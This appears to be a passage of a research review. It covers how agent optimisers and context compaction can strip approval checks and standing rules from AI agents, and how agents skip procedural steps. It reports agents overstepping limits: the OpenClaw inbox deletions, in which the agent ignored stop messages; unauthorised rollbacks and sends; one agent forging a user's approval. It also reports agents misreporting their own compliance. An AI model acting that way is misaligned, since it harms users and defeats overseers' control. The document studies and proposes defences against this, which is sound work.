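Ren and Wang tested AgentPRO with a DeepSeek model on 115 AppWorld tasks, which they chose because the ordinary agent had completed them in an earlier run. AgentPRO completed 110 of them and used, on average, 41.85% fewer tokens and 6.61% less time than the ordinary agent. The ordinary agent might fail some of the tasks on a second attempt, so the five failures don't show how much harm the optimiser did. Ren and Wang also say the results don't establish that the success rate stayed the same.

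The AgentPRO paper examines 107 tasks that the ordinary agent and two versions of AgentPRO all completed. The optimiser removed 144 authentication acknowledgements and reused reads in 78 of the tasks. The acknowledgements appear to be extra exchanges in which the model confirms that a login has worked. They are not approvals from a person, and AgentPRO removes one only after testing that the stage has met its goal, so their removal is not evidence of lost safeguards.

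Almost all the tokens saved on these tasks were input tokens. AgentPRO shortened the prompts in all 107 tasks, and shortening a prompt doesn't require skipping any step in the work. The study didn't measure how much each kind of change contributed to the savings. But in the R&B example, replacing repeated reads with checks didn't clearly save tokens or time. If this is typical, an agent could keep a second read that verifies something and lose little of the savings.

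In a task about correcting a rent payment, one configuration of AgentPRO sent the correction twice and failed, while the full version sent it once and passed. The results don't show that a missing check caused the duplicate, but a gate with single-use approvals could have blocked it.

### Declaring what an optimiser must preserve

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, present a programming language in which developers declare an agent's effects, such as reading a file, requesting approval or changing a file. The compiler works out which effects a program may request and in what order. It can then compare this summary with a rule such as:

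`Approval.request >> Repo.apply`

The rule requires a request for approval before any change to the code repository. If some paths through the program follow the rule and others break it, the compiler adds a monitor that enforces it during the run. The summary also includes changes that a test environment only simulates, so a test run can reveal a missing approval without changing any files.

The compiler accepted the two valid programs in a set of six small tests and rejected the other four, which had deliberate errors. One of the four had no approval, and another requested approval after the change.

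The optimiser must preserve a program's results and effects. Tan and colleagues compared both before and after optimisation in 26 synthetic workflows and found no differences. Of these studies, this comparison comes closest to measuring whether checks survive, because deleting a declared approval would change the summary. The optimised programs took 23.2% less time, not counting time spent waiting for models or networks.

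The rule permits any sequence of approvals and changes that starts with an approval, so an agent can make ten changes after a single request. The agent also only has to ask, so the rule is satisfied even if nobody agrees. ETAS therefore still needs something like a gate. The program has to test the answer separately, and the software that carries out the change has to verify that the consent covers that particular change.

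A separate group of optimisations shortens what the model reads. Together, they cut input tokens by 67.8% on 12 workflows, all of which still gave correct results. One removes data fields that the task doesn't seem to need. If it removed dates of birth from the customer records, the agent could still ask the owner to approve the merge list, but the list might no longer show which pairs are father and son.

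### Removing whole steps to save time

Other optimisers don't consider what a step is for. *Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026) describes LAWA, which speeds up workflows where several agents work on one task. Each node in the workflow is a call to an agent with a particular role, such as writing code or auditing it. The total time is that of the slowest path from start to finish:

T(G) = the largest sum of step times along any path through workflow G

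LAWA can shorten this path by removing a node and connecting the nodes before it directly to those after it, or by removing the dependency between two nodes so that they run at the same time. It tries removing each node except the entry and exit, discards any workflow predicted to score lower than the original, and keeps the fastest of the rest.

The prediction comes from a model trained on 2,048 random workflows, each tested on 30 or 50 sample tasks. Without this filter, accuracy on a programming benchmark fell by 2.74 percentage points after five changes, instead of rising by 1.75 points. But the filter can prevent only losses that lower the score.

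In one example, a programming workflow started as a chain of agents that solved 63.9% of problems. LAWA first let two agents run in parallel, which raised accuracy to 64.1%. It then removed the second of two ComplianceChecker steps, which the paper describes as redundant, and accuracy rose to 65.6%. The second checker may have been unnecessary, but the score counted only correct programs, so a checker that enforced a company's rules without making more programs correct would have looked redundant too.

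LAWA was the fastest method on six of seven benchmarks and had the best average rank for accuracy. When only one agent ran at a time, it mainly removed nodes, making 64 removals and 19 changes to run steps in parallel. A single agent working through a merged plan is in a similar position, since it gains little from parallel steps.

### What would happen to the customer-account checks

Suppose each optimiser received the eight-step plan for deleting and merging accounts. By their published rules, the checks could fare as follows:

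| System | Backup tests (A2 and B2) | Approvals (A3 and B3) |
|---|---|---|
| AWO | B2 may count as a repeat of A2, so a meta-tool could leave it out | Both count as actions, but two requests in a row may become one loop |
| AgentPRO | Both stay if they name different backups | Both stay if the plan distinguishes them; otherwise A3 might also count for B3 |
| ETAS | Both stay if developers declare them as effects | The optimiser keeps both, but a general rule would also accept a plan without B3 |
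| LAWA | Either can go if the predicted score doesn't fall | Either can go, or run at the same time as the change it should authorize |

For AWO, the outcome depends on how the company records a backup test. If the test counts as a read and a rule replaces the backup's number with a placeholder, A2 and B2 become identical entries in the set. A run that tests the second backup then looks the same as one that doesn't. The expert can prevent this by recording tests as actions, keeping the backup numbers, and ending any meta-tool before a protected check.

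AgentPRO would probably keep B2, since the new backup is a different input. B3 is at risk because observation binding could reuse a general "approved" from A3 unless the plan has separate facts for the two approvals. Fusing A3 and A4 is also risky, because the model would write the deletion code before seeing the owner's reply, which might be "yes, except the third account". AgentPRO's rules require a pause when a later choice depends on an unseen response, but the plan has to record that dependency.

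In ETAS, the company could declare a separate effect for each of the two approvals and require each approval before the action it covers. The compiler would then reject a plan that merges accounts without B3. The company should also declare the backup tests as effects. If a test is just a calculation whose result is never used, an optimiser could remove it without changing the program's results or declared effects.

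LAWA would be most likely to remove B3, since it favors removing slow steps, as the greedy version of Action Elimination does. Running B3 and B4 at the same time would be just as bad, since the agent could merge the accounts while the owner was still reading the list. LAWA already exempts the entry and exit nodes from removal, so a simple remedy is for a developer to exempt the protected checks too and forbid any change that lets an action start before its check has finished.

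### What the scores reward

| System | What the researchers measured | Did they measure whether checks survived? |
|---|---|---|
| AWO | Model calls, tokens, cost, time and task success | No |
| AgentPRO | Tokens, time, task success and the cost of recovering from errors | No |
| ETAS | Time, tokens, correct results and declared effects | Partly, through the effects and the six test programs |
| LAWA | Time, tokens and accuracy | No |

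A task score can reveal a missing check if leaving it out causes an error during the test. AppWorld's tests caught the second rent correction, for example. But an agent that merges the right accounts without asking gets the same final result as one that asks first.

Rare errors are also easy to miss. Suppose a check prevents a serious error in one run out of 1,000. In a sample of 50 runs, the error has about a 95% chance of never coming up. The check would then add time without improving the score, even if the harm from one wrong merge would outweigh all the time saved by removing the check.

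Optimising for a score can also add checks. In one experiment in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), an optimiser called SkillOpt expanded the instruction "Solve the task" into a 347-word file. Under the new instructions, the agent must read back the records it has changed before reporting that it has finished, and must not assume that approval for one action covers others. These checks probably helped the agent get the records right, which suggests that optimisers can learn to include a check when leaving it out lowers the score.

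An optimiser can also leave a workflow alone when the traces don't contain enough information. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a system that turns traces into mostly fixed workflows. It reduced a procedure for requesting money on Venmo from 34 calls to 11, and the resulting workflow passed 15 of 21 tests. When the workflow needed a branch that the traces had never shown, it handed the task on instead of acting. The system built no workflow for another task, involving Spotify and the to-do app Todoist, because the traces didn't fully determine an irreversible action. The company could apply the same rule to B4 by having the optimiser leave the merge as a separate step if the traces don't show which approval covered which pairs.

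## Keeping approvals and rules when the history is summarised

The marks described so far protect a check that is already in the plan. But an agent plans an approval only if its context includes the requirement. If compaction leaves the rule "ask before merging" out of the summary, the agent's next plan won't contain B3, so there will be nothing to mark.

The evidence on rules disappearing from summaries is more direct than the evidence on merging. It includes a reported incident, several simulated experiments and a study of real coding sessions, none of which involved merged plans.

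### The February 2026 inbox incident

On 23 February 2026, Meta safety researcher Summer Yue posted on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, had deleted emails from her inbox against her instructions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old email in other accounts when she asked it to look at this inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

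Willison quotes Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing and told it three times to stop, but it kept running commands. One command, labelled the "nuclear option" in a comment, was to delete every email from before 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue had to run to the computer to stop the agent.

That is what Yue reported seeing. She says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her explanation is plausible, but TechCrunch could not verify what happened, and suggests in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox. In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw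 AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed one.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored Yue's new messages. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware, and all of her messages were longer than that. The agent later said that it had broken her instruction. But she had apparently just reminded it of the instruction, so its answer doesn't show whether the summary had kept the instruction.

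Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Goldman reports that it deleted the entire inbox, while TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports more than 200 deleted. Windows Central and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) both give "hundreds". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. The commands in the screenshot targeted old emails, which fits "hundreds" better than "entire inbox".

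### Repeating the incident as an experiment

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compaction could cause such deletions. The researchers gave an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The inbox came to about 157,000 tokens. The software compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens, using the same summary instructions as OpenClaw.

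The researchers produced 20 summaries in this way and continued the session from each one five times, with messages such as "Keep going." None of the messages gave permission to delete anything. The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continued sessions. In 28 of those 30, the rule was missing from the summary.

| | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
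|---|---|---|
| Summary kept the rule | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Summary dropped the rule | 75 | 28 (37%) |

So losing the rule made a deletion much more likely, but not certain. The numbers are less precise than they look, because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, five of which kept the rule. The zero also comes from an earlier stage of the same sessions, when the agent was still reading the inbox, so some of the increase could be due to the later stage of the work and not to compaction.

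### How many rules survive

Wang and colleagues then built a larger test called CONPACT. They wrote 15 standing rules, such as showing a message before sending it, staying out of a confidential folder, or using metric units. They added each rule to the first user message of 150 long histories from chats, tool use and research. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Its verdicts matched a human judge's on all 50 summaries that both assessed.

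On average, only 17% of the rules survived across eight compaction methods and the three settings, with individual results ranging from 0% to 98%. The table shows six of the eight methods.

| Compaction method | Chat | Tool use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which keeps selected words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general instructions | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
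| gpt-oss-120b, instructions with a section for constraints | 0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general instructions | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, instructions with a section for constraints | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini kept about half of the rules on average, even though its histories were more than twice as long. The other methods kept about 6%. A section for constraints usually helped with tool use and research, but not with chats.

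Rules also survived more often when they appeared later in the history. With gpt-oss-120b and the section for constraints, 36% of rules in the tool-use histories survived if they were at the start, 57% if in the middle, and 80% if in the last user message. More rules survived in shorter histories, up to about 90% at 10,000 tokens. Calling a rule important or repeating it also helped, but neither reliably preserved it.

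*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines 44 real coding sessions of people using Claude Code. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and another model call judged whether the next summary still conveyed them. By this measure, the summaries kept 81% of the constraints, or about 75% when a model from another company was the judge.

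| Kind of constraint | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Add this button | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch this file | 36.8% |

"Ask before merging" is a process instruction, so the 81% average is too optimistic for the rule behind B3.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. All of CONPACT's rules are about how to work or answer, whereas more than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions were feature requirements, which rarely disappear. This can't explain the whole gap, because even process instructions survived 64% of the time in the coding sessions.

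The rules in CONPACT were also harder to keep. Each one appeared once, at the beginning of a long history that usually had nothing to do with it. In the coding sessions, the constraints came from the user's project, and the researchers counted only those that still applied when compaction happened. The judge for the coding sessions also accepted a summary that clearly implied a constraint without stating it.

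The compaction method probably also matters a lot. Two of the eight methods in CONPACT don't write a summary and kept almost nothing, which lowers the average. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them, so natural wording isn't enough to reach 81%. The methods in that test were either simple or used fairly small open models to write summaries, while the real sessions used Claude Code.

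Neither percentage applies to agents in general. A company would have to measure the loss with its own model, summary instructions and rules.

### Why rules about how to work are lost

A summary has to let the agent continue the task. One standard set of instructions in CONPACT calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The agent can't continue without the goal and the next step, but it can continue without the approval rule, though not correctly. Salle and colleagues suggest that this is why summaries lose such rules first.

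A rule about how to work also doesn't show up in the product. If a summary omits a button that the user asked for, the agent may find the button in the code it has already written. But nothing in a customer table shows that the owner must approve a merge. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *The Missing Boundary* that people naturally describe progress by what they have done and what comes next, so a summary can leave out a prohibition and still seem complete.

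Suppose that the agent has finished task A and the software compacts the history to this:

> Goal: clean up the customer accounts. Done: backed up the accounts, tested the backup, got the owner's approval, deleted 300 inactive accounts. Next: merge 40 duplicate pairs.

Everything in this invented summary is true, and the agent can continue from it. But it omits the rule to ask before merging, and "got the owner's approval" no longer specifies that the owner approved only the deletions. An agent reading this could reasonably conclude that it may merge. The studies tested the loss of rules, not the loss of an approval's scope, but the second could do the same damage.

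Later summaries can make the loss worse because they build on earlier ones. Salle and colleagues gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, although the summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.7.

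Compaction removes the reason for including B3, whereas Action Elimination removes the step itself after finding that the plan still reaches its goal without it. Anyone who compares the plans before and after Action Elimination can see that B3 is missing. After compaction, the agent may write a new plan with no redundant or deleted steps, and a precondition on the old plan's B4 won't help if the new plan omits it. Losing the reason for B3 can also affect every later merge in the session, including merges nobody had planned when the software wrote the summary.

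### What agents do without the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) introduced ConstraintRot, which tests whether an agent attempts a forbidden action when asked to after its history has been compacted. In one task, a company doesn't allow emails to outside addresses. The agent does other work, the software compacts the history, and the user then asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. The software records whether the agent tries to send it, so no model has to judge the result.

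The main experiment had 1,323 episodes, covering nine tasks, seven models and seven conditions. No model broke the rule when it was in the full history. After compaction, agents broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When there was no rule, agents did what it would have forbidden in 47% of episodes. Sending a contract to a lawyer is normally helpful, so an agent that no longer has the rule has little reason to refuse.

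In a subset of 405 episodes with compaction, the agents broke 38% of the rules missing from the summary and none of those that had survived in it. Compaction increased violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models tend to follow general norms even without a reminder. The rule behind B3 is specific to the company, so the agent's general training may not make up for its absence from the summary.

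Chen also had some models continue from summaries that other models had written. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Each figure comes from only 15 episodes, but the large difference suggests that a company should test the model that writes the summaries as well as the one that does the work.

The histories in this test were only a few thousand tokens long, and the summaries had a tight word limit. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, so the 30% depends on the settings. But the loss also occurred with LangMem, a tool developers use to summarise agents' histories. With LangMem's summaries, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 70% of 20 episodes.

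Ying and colleagues removed the rules on purpose, which makes the effect of losing them easier to isolate. They tested five models on simulated office and technical tasks in which a forbidden action was available but a permitted way to proceed also existed. For four of the tasks, they compared three versions of the history:

| What the agent had | Runs | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 100 | 0% |
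| Summary with the rules | 100 | 0% |
| Summary without the rules | 100 | 87% |

In one task, the agent was asked to prepare to return a live service to an earlier version, a change that needed the release owner's approval. A trial run failed. When the summary included the approval rule, the agent reported the failure and asked the owner what to do, but when the rule was missing, the same model changed the live service without asking.

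The experiment shows that a history can be shortened without causing harm, but not how often real summaries lose rules, because the researchers decided what to leave out. The 87% is also somewhat high because they chose four tasks where agents had often gone wrong. Across all ten tasks in that group, the rate without the rules was 62%. In an earlier set of six tasks, agents that could see the rules still took unauthorised actions in 9% of the runs where a forbidden action was available.

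Evidence from less controlled work is weaker. In the real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues looked at constraints that became relevant again and found that agents broke 7 of 24 dropped ones (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). In the programming tasks with rules against cheating, agents broke a dropped rule after 0.6% of compactions and a preserved one after 0.3%. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

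This is consistent with the experiments, which deliberately gave the agent a chance to break the rule soon after compaction. In the coding sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. When Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it usually did so before its first compaction, so a lost rule can't explain those cases. The controlled experiments are more relevant to the customer accounts, because the merge comes right after the summary and the agent is certain to need the rule.

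### Restating, extracting and pinning rules

The simplest remedy is for the user to repeat the rule after compaction. In the inbox experiment, with the same summaries, this reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote something that looked like the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already deleting. The user also has to notice that compaction has happened.

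Another option is to improve the summary instructions. Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to preserve every continuing rule. On the chat histories, this raised the share of rules that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another, but most rules still disappeared.

Their best remedy was a separate rule extractor. It works as follows:

1. After each user message, a small model looks for instructions that should stay in force.
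2. It adds any new rule to a list outside the conversation.
3. When the software compacts the history, it attaches the whole list to the summary.

The extractor preserved 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the setting. In a multiple-choice test of what the agent would do next, the share of answers that followed the rule rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extractor was least reliable for rules about actions, such as asking before sending an email, and preserved 88% of these.

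These results may be somewhat optimistic. The rules in the main test began with "For the rest of this session", which makes them easy to recognise. The extractor ignores instructions that seem to apply only to the current task, so it might have ignored Yue's, which was part of a request about one inbox. It also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a company document that the agent opens. It never removes rules from the list, so a rule that the user later withdraws could stay there.

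A company that already knows its rules can skip the search by pinning them. The software keeps their exact wording outside the summary and inserts it again after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, this reduced violations from 30% to 0%. The pinned text was about 47 tokens long, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test.

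The 0% result may not hold when an agent keeps working long after the rule reappears. Each episode in ConstraintRot ended with a single decision soon after that point, while the agent in the inbox experiment could work through hundreds more steps. Pinning also requires a rule that someone can write down, so it can't protect an expectation that nobody has stated. Hostile text in the emails or files an agent reads can make the loss of rules worse, and can sometimes override even a pinned rule.

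Where a rule is stored affects whether the agent still follows it after compaction. In another test, Chen put the same rule in different places before compacting the history. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system message, a set of instructions that the software didn't compact. They rose by 50 percentage points when it was in an ordinary user message and by 45 points when it was a memory entry in the history. A rule in a memory file is therefore safe only if the software reloads the file after compaction. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction, but Yue's instruction was only in the chat when the deletions began.

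| Remedy | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the rule | A user who notices the compaction | The agent acts before the user repeats the rule, or ignores it |
| Better summary instructions | One more instruction | The summary still leaves the rule out |
| Rule extractor | A small model that reads every user message | The extractor misses a rule or keeps an outdated one |
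| Pinning | A written list of rules | The rule isn't on the list, or the agent doesn't follow it |

### Rules and approvals for the customer accounts

The company knows its rules before the agent starts, so it can pin them and use an extractor only for instructions that the owner adds along the way. For task B, the pinned text could be:

> Before merging accounts, get the owner's approval of the exact list of pairs. Approval of deletions does not count. Make and test a new backup after the last change. If you cannot find an approval for the current list, ask.

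The last sentence tells the agent what to do when the summary is unclear. Without it, the agent might rely on the words "got the owner's approval".

Pinning doesn't suit approvals, because each one covers a single list and can expire. Before B4, the agent should read the gate's approval record instead of relying on the summary. Only the software that receives the owner's reply should be able to create that record. Otherwise, an agent could write its own approval, much as one did in the inbox experiment.

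If the software compacts the history while the agent is waiting for the owner, the summary may not record exactly which pairs the agent asked about. Compacting is safer after A4, when task A is complete, and before the agent prepares the merge list. Shorter histories tend to lose fewer rules, but compacting more often creates more opportunities to lose them. In a test by Chen, violations rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds. The software should therefore copy the rules from the original list each time, not from the previous summary.

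If the owner changes a rule, for example by allowing merges of accounts with the same tax number, the company has to update the pinned list too. Otherwise, the summary may contain the new rule while the pinned list still contains the old one, and the agent has to guess which applies. The owner should make such changes through a settings page or another channel that the agent can't write to. A gate on B4 should use the same list, so that it still blocks the merge if the agent doesn't follow the rule.

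## Making sure the agent carries out the checks in the plan

Even if B2 and B3 are still in the agent's plan after merging, shortening and compaction, the agent may go straight from the backup to the merge. Researchers can measure this kind of failure fairly directly by giving agents a procedure and comparing it with the trace. The studies below did not test merged plans, and most used small or older models, so they are better evidence of which steps agents leave out than of how often a current agent would skip B3.

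### How MANTRA tests a trace

MANTRA, the benchmark from Anand and colleagues, turns manuals into tasks that a program can grade. The manuals cover company purchasing, airline cabin safety, three kinds of customer service and the work of a doctor in a video game. For each task, GPT-5.4 read a few passages from a manual and wrote a request for the agent, along with several tests of the trace:

| Form of test | When the trace passes |
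|---|---|
| Required call | The agent calls a certain tool with certain inputs |
| Forbidden call | The agent never makes that call |
| Conditional order | If the agent makes call X, call Y comes first |
| Required order | The agent makes both calls, Y before X |

For the customer accounts, a conditional order test suits B3. An agent that asks the owner, gets a "no" and doesn't merge would pass this test, but would fail one that requires both calls.

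A language model can write a wrong test, so the same model also described each passage as preconditions and effects for every tool. A solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical formulas, then looked for sequences of up to 16 tool calls on which the two versions gave different results. If a sequence passed every test but broke a precondition, the tests might be too loose. If the preconditions allowed a sequence that failed just one test, that test might be too strict. The model proposed repairs for up to five rounds.

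Of 703 generated tasks, 285 remained after this process and a final inspection by the researchers. They found no task where the model had made the same mistake in both versions. But both versions came from the same passages, so a rule elsewhere in the manual could be missing from both. In one task, the tests accepted only cookies as food for a diabetic patient, because the list of other suitable foods was in a passage the model hadn't received. The researchers corrected this by hand.

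### Calls that agents never made

Six small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, attempted every task five times. Altogether, they failed 10,895 tests:

| Reason for failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| The agent never made the call that sets the order for another one | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
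| The agent took none of several permitted options | 1% |

Missing calls therefore explain 76% of the failures, but this is not the share of safeguards that agents skipped. The count includes calls made with the wrong inputs, and omitted calls that do the job itself, such as booking a flight. Some agents made no calls at all, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 21% of its failures on cabin safety. One omission can also fail several tests. In a task about an unruly passenger, three of the nine tests depend on the call that notifies the pilot.

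Still, the calls that agents most often left out were mainly lookups. Agents failed to look up an item's details 615 times, the stock level 449 times and an order 357 times. Skipping these checks had consequences, since the most common forbidden call in the purchasing tasks was ordering new hardware, which the manual allows only after the agent has checked the stock or refurbished units.

Agents also made the opposite mistake. In the customer-service tasks, they handed the customer to a human 224 times when they should have handled the request themselves under the policy. Telling an agent to ask whenever it is unsure could make this mistake more common.

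### Writing before reading

Anand and colleagues also measured how often an agent changed something before looking anything up. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among five of the models.

| Manual | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin safety | 35.2% | 66.3% |
| Video-game doctor | 19.1% | 69.8% |
| Airline customer service | 0% | 31.4% |
| Retail customer service | 0% | 8.4% |
| Telecom customer service | 20.0% | 40.6% |

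These rates are only a rough guide. Some tasks may have nothing to look up first, and a single irrelevant lookup is enough to count as reading before writing. In one retail task, where a customer wanted to swap an item in an order, three models all read before writing, but two didn't read enough. They looked up the order, changed it immediately, and failed all five attempts. The largest open model, Qwen3.6, made six lookups, which showed that the order could no longer be changed, so it left the order alone and passed every time.

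The same could happen with B4. An agent that opens the merge list and then merges the accounts has looked something up, but it hasn't tested the backup or found the owner's approval.

### Fifty files in one call

The behaviour closest to merging in these studies is handling items together when told to handle them one by one. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gave agents 50 files to check and two ways to read them, individually or with one batch call. Shin tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all now old, and measured the share of files that the agent read individually.

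| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" | "Check these files" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% | 0% |

The first column is a fairer test than the last, whose zeros Shin emphasises, because it includes an explicit ban on batch reading. Under that ban, four models read nearly all the files individually, while GPT-4o and Llama mostly or entirely ignored it. The average was about 66%. For the last column, Shin reports that Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions before using the batch call, but if "check these files" was the whole instruction, that call didn't break any rule.

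Whether batching does harm depends on what the batch call returns. If it returns the full text of every file, the agent may miss little, but if it returns a summary, the agent has done one inspection instead of 50. None of the 50 was redundant by the duplicate test, because each concerned a different file.

Other tasks in the study had different procedures, and the results varied widely:

| Procedure | Average compliance |
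|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Read a file, report the findings, then go on to the next | 63% |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Record the reason for each decision | 97% |

Masking personal data is the only clear safeguard in this list, and agents almost always failed to do it in the required order. That task had no batch tool, so a shortcut tool can't fully explain the failures. The second row is more encouraging, because five of the six models read at least half of the files individually when they had to report on each file before opening the next.

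An agent's own account of what it did is unreliable. Nine people read only the agents' text and judged whether they had followed the procedure. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. Auditing the trace avoids this problem.

### Scoring the order of steps

Agents can also make every required call and still get the order wrong. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, describe a language for writing rules about traces, such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation". A program compares the trace with the rules and computes a score:

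C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

A score of 1 means the agent followed every rule. The rules about order and the number of calls have the highest weights, so one wrong number early in an otherwise correct trace doesn't ruin its score.

This makes sense for training, but an average can hide a missing safeguard. An agent that follows nine of ten equally weighted rules but skips the owner's approval scores 0.9. For a protected check, the company should look at the score for that rule instead of the average.

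Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures that required 2 to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. Unlike in MANTRA, the models lost most of their score on the order of the calls. They passed 86% to 98% of the tests on the number of calls, but only 11% to 69% of those on the overall sequence.

The difference between the tasks probably explains this. In the arithmetic tasks, the prompt spells out the procedure and each result feeds into the answer, so an agent that skips a call usually gets the wrong number. In MANTRA, the agent has to find the relevant rule in a manual, and a purchase can go through even if the agent doesn't check the stock. B2 and B3 are more like the stock check, because the merge works without them.

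Some of the ordering errors may also have been harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of the sequence tests but gave the right answer 94% of the time. Elkoussy and Perez think many errors came from agents making several calls at once when the procedure required them one after another. This may be harmless in arithmetic, but an agent that requests approval and merges the accounts in the same step does so before it knows whether the merge was approved.

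### Warnings, blocks and training

The same rules can stop a call before it takes effect. In one setting, when a call broke a rule, the software blocked it and warned the agent. If the agent's next call was identical, the software let it through.

| Model | Score alone | Score with warnings | Correct answers alone | Correct answers with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 33% | 30% |
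| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 51% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 43% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 56% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 99% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 94% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 83% | 77% |

Warnings improved the scores of five models. The average share of correct answers also rose by about two percentage points, but only because two models made large gains, while the other five gave fewer correct answers. A company that adds warnings should therefore measure whether its agent still completes the work.

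Agents rarely overrode a block by repeating the call. They did so after about 1% of the warnings about sequence and 4% of those about inputs. Even so, a gate on B4 should not allow this override, because it would let an agent merge the accounts just by making the same call twice.

A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. The average share of correct answers fell from 65% to 52%, partly because agents could no longer correct themselves. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping in the middle of a procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state. So if B3 is missing, the gate should block the merge but let the run continue.

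The company can't enforce some rules by blocking individual calls. For example, if the agent has to inspect the merged accounts at some point after B4, no single call breaks that rule, because the agent could still inspect them later. The company can instead block the agent's final "finished" message until the trace contains the inspection.

The compliance score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short examples. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, and the rest depended on whether the answer was correct and how closely the trace matched a correct one.

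| Test | Score before | Score after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures with a new structure | 0.63 | 0.80 | 8% | 46% |
| Familiar procedures with new tool names | 0.65 | 0.77 | 23% | 62% |
| Full benchmark | 0.56 | 0.78 | 13% | 57% |

On the full benchmark, the trained model also made about 9 calls per task instead of 50, so following the procedure better didn't require more calls. But it got worse at one kind of nested loop, where correct answers fell from six out of seven to one out of seven. Because the reward had three parts, it is unclear how much the compliance score contributed. It is also unclear whether the method would work as well for larger models or for steps that don't affect the answer.

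### Why agents skip steps they can see

An agent may skip a planned check for at least four reasons, and more than one may apply. It may have learned in training to save effort, or it may judge the check unnecessary, lose track of what it has already done, or misread the procedure.

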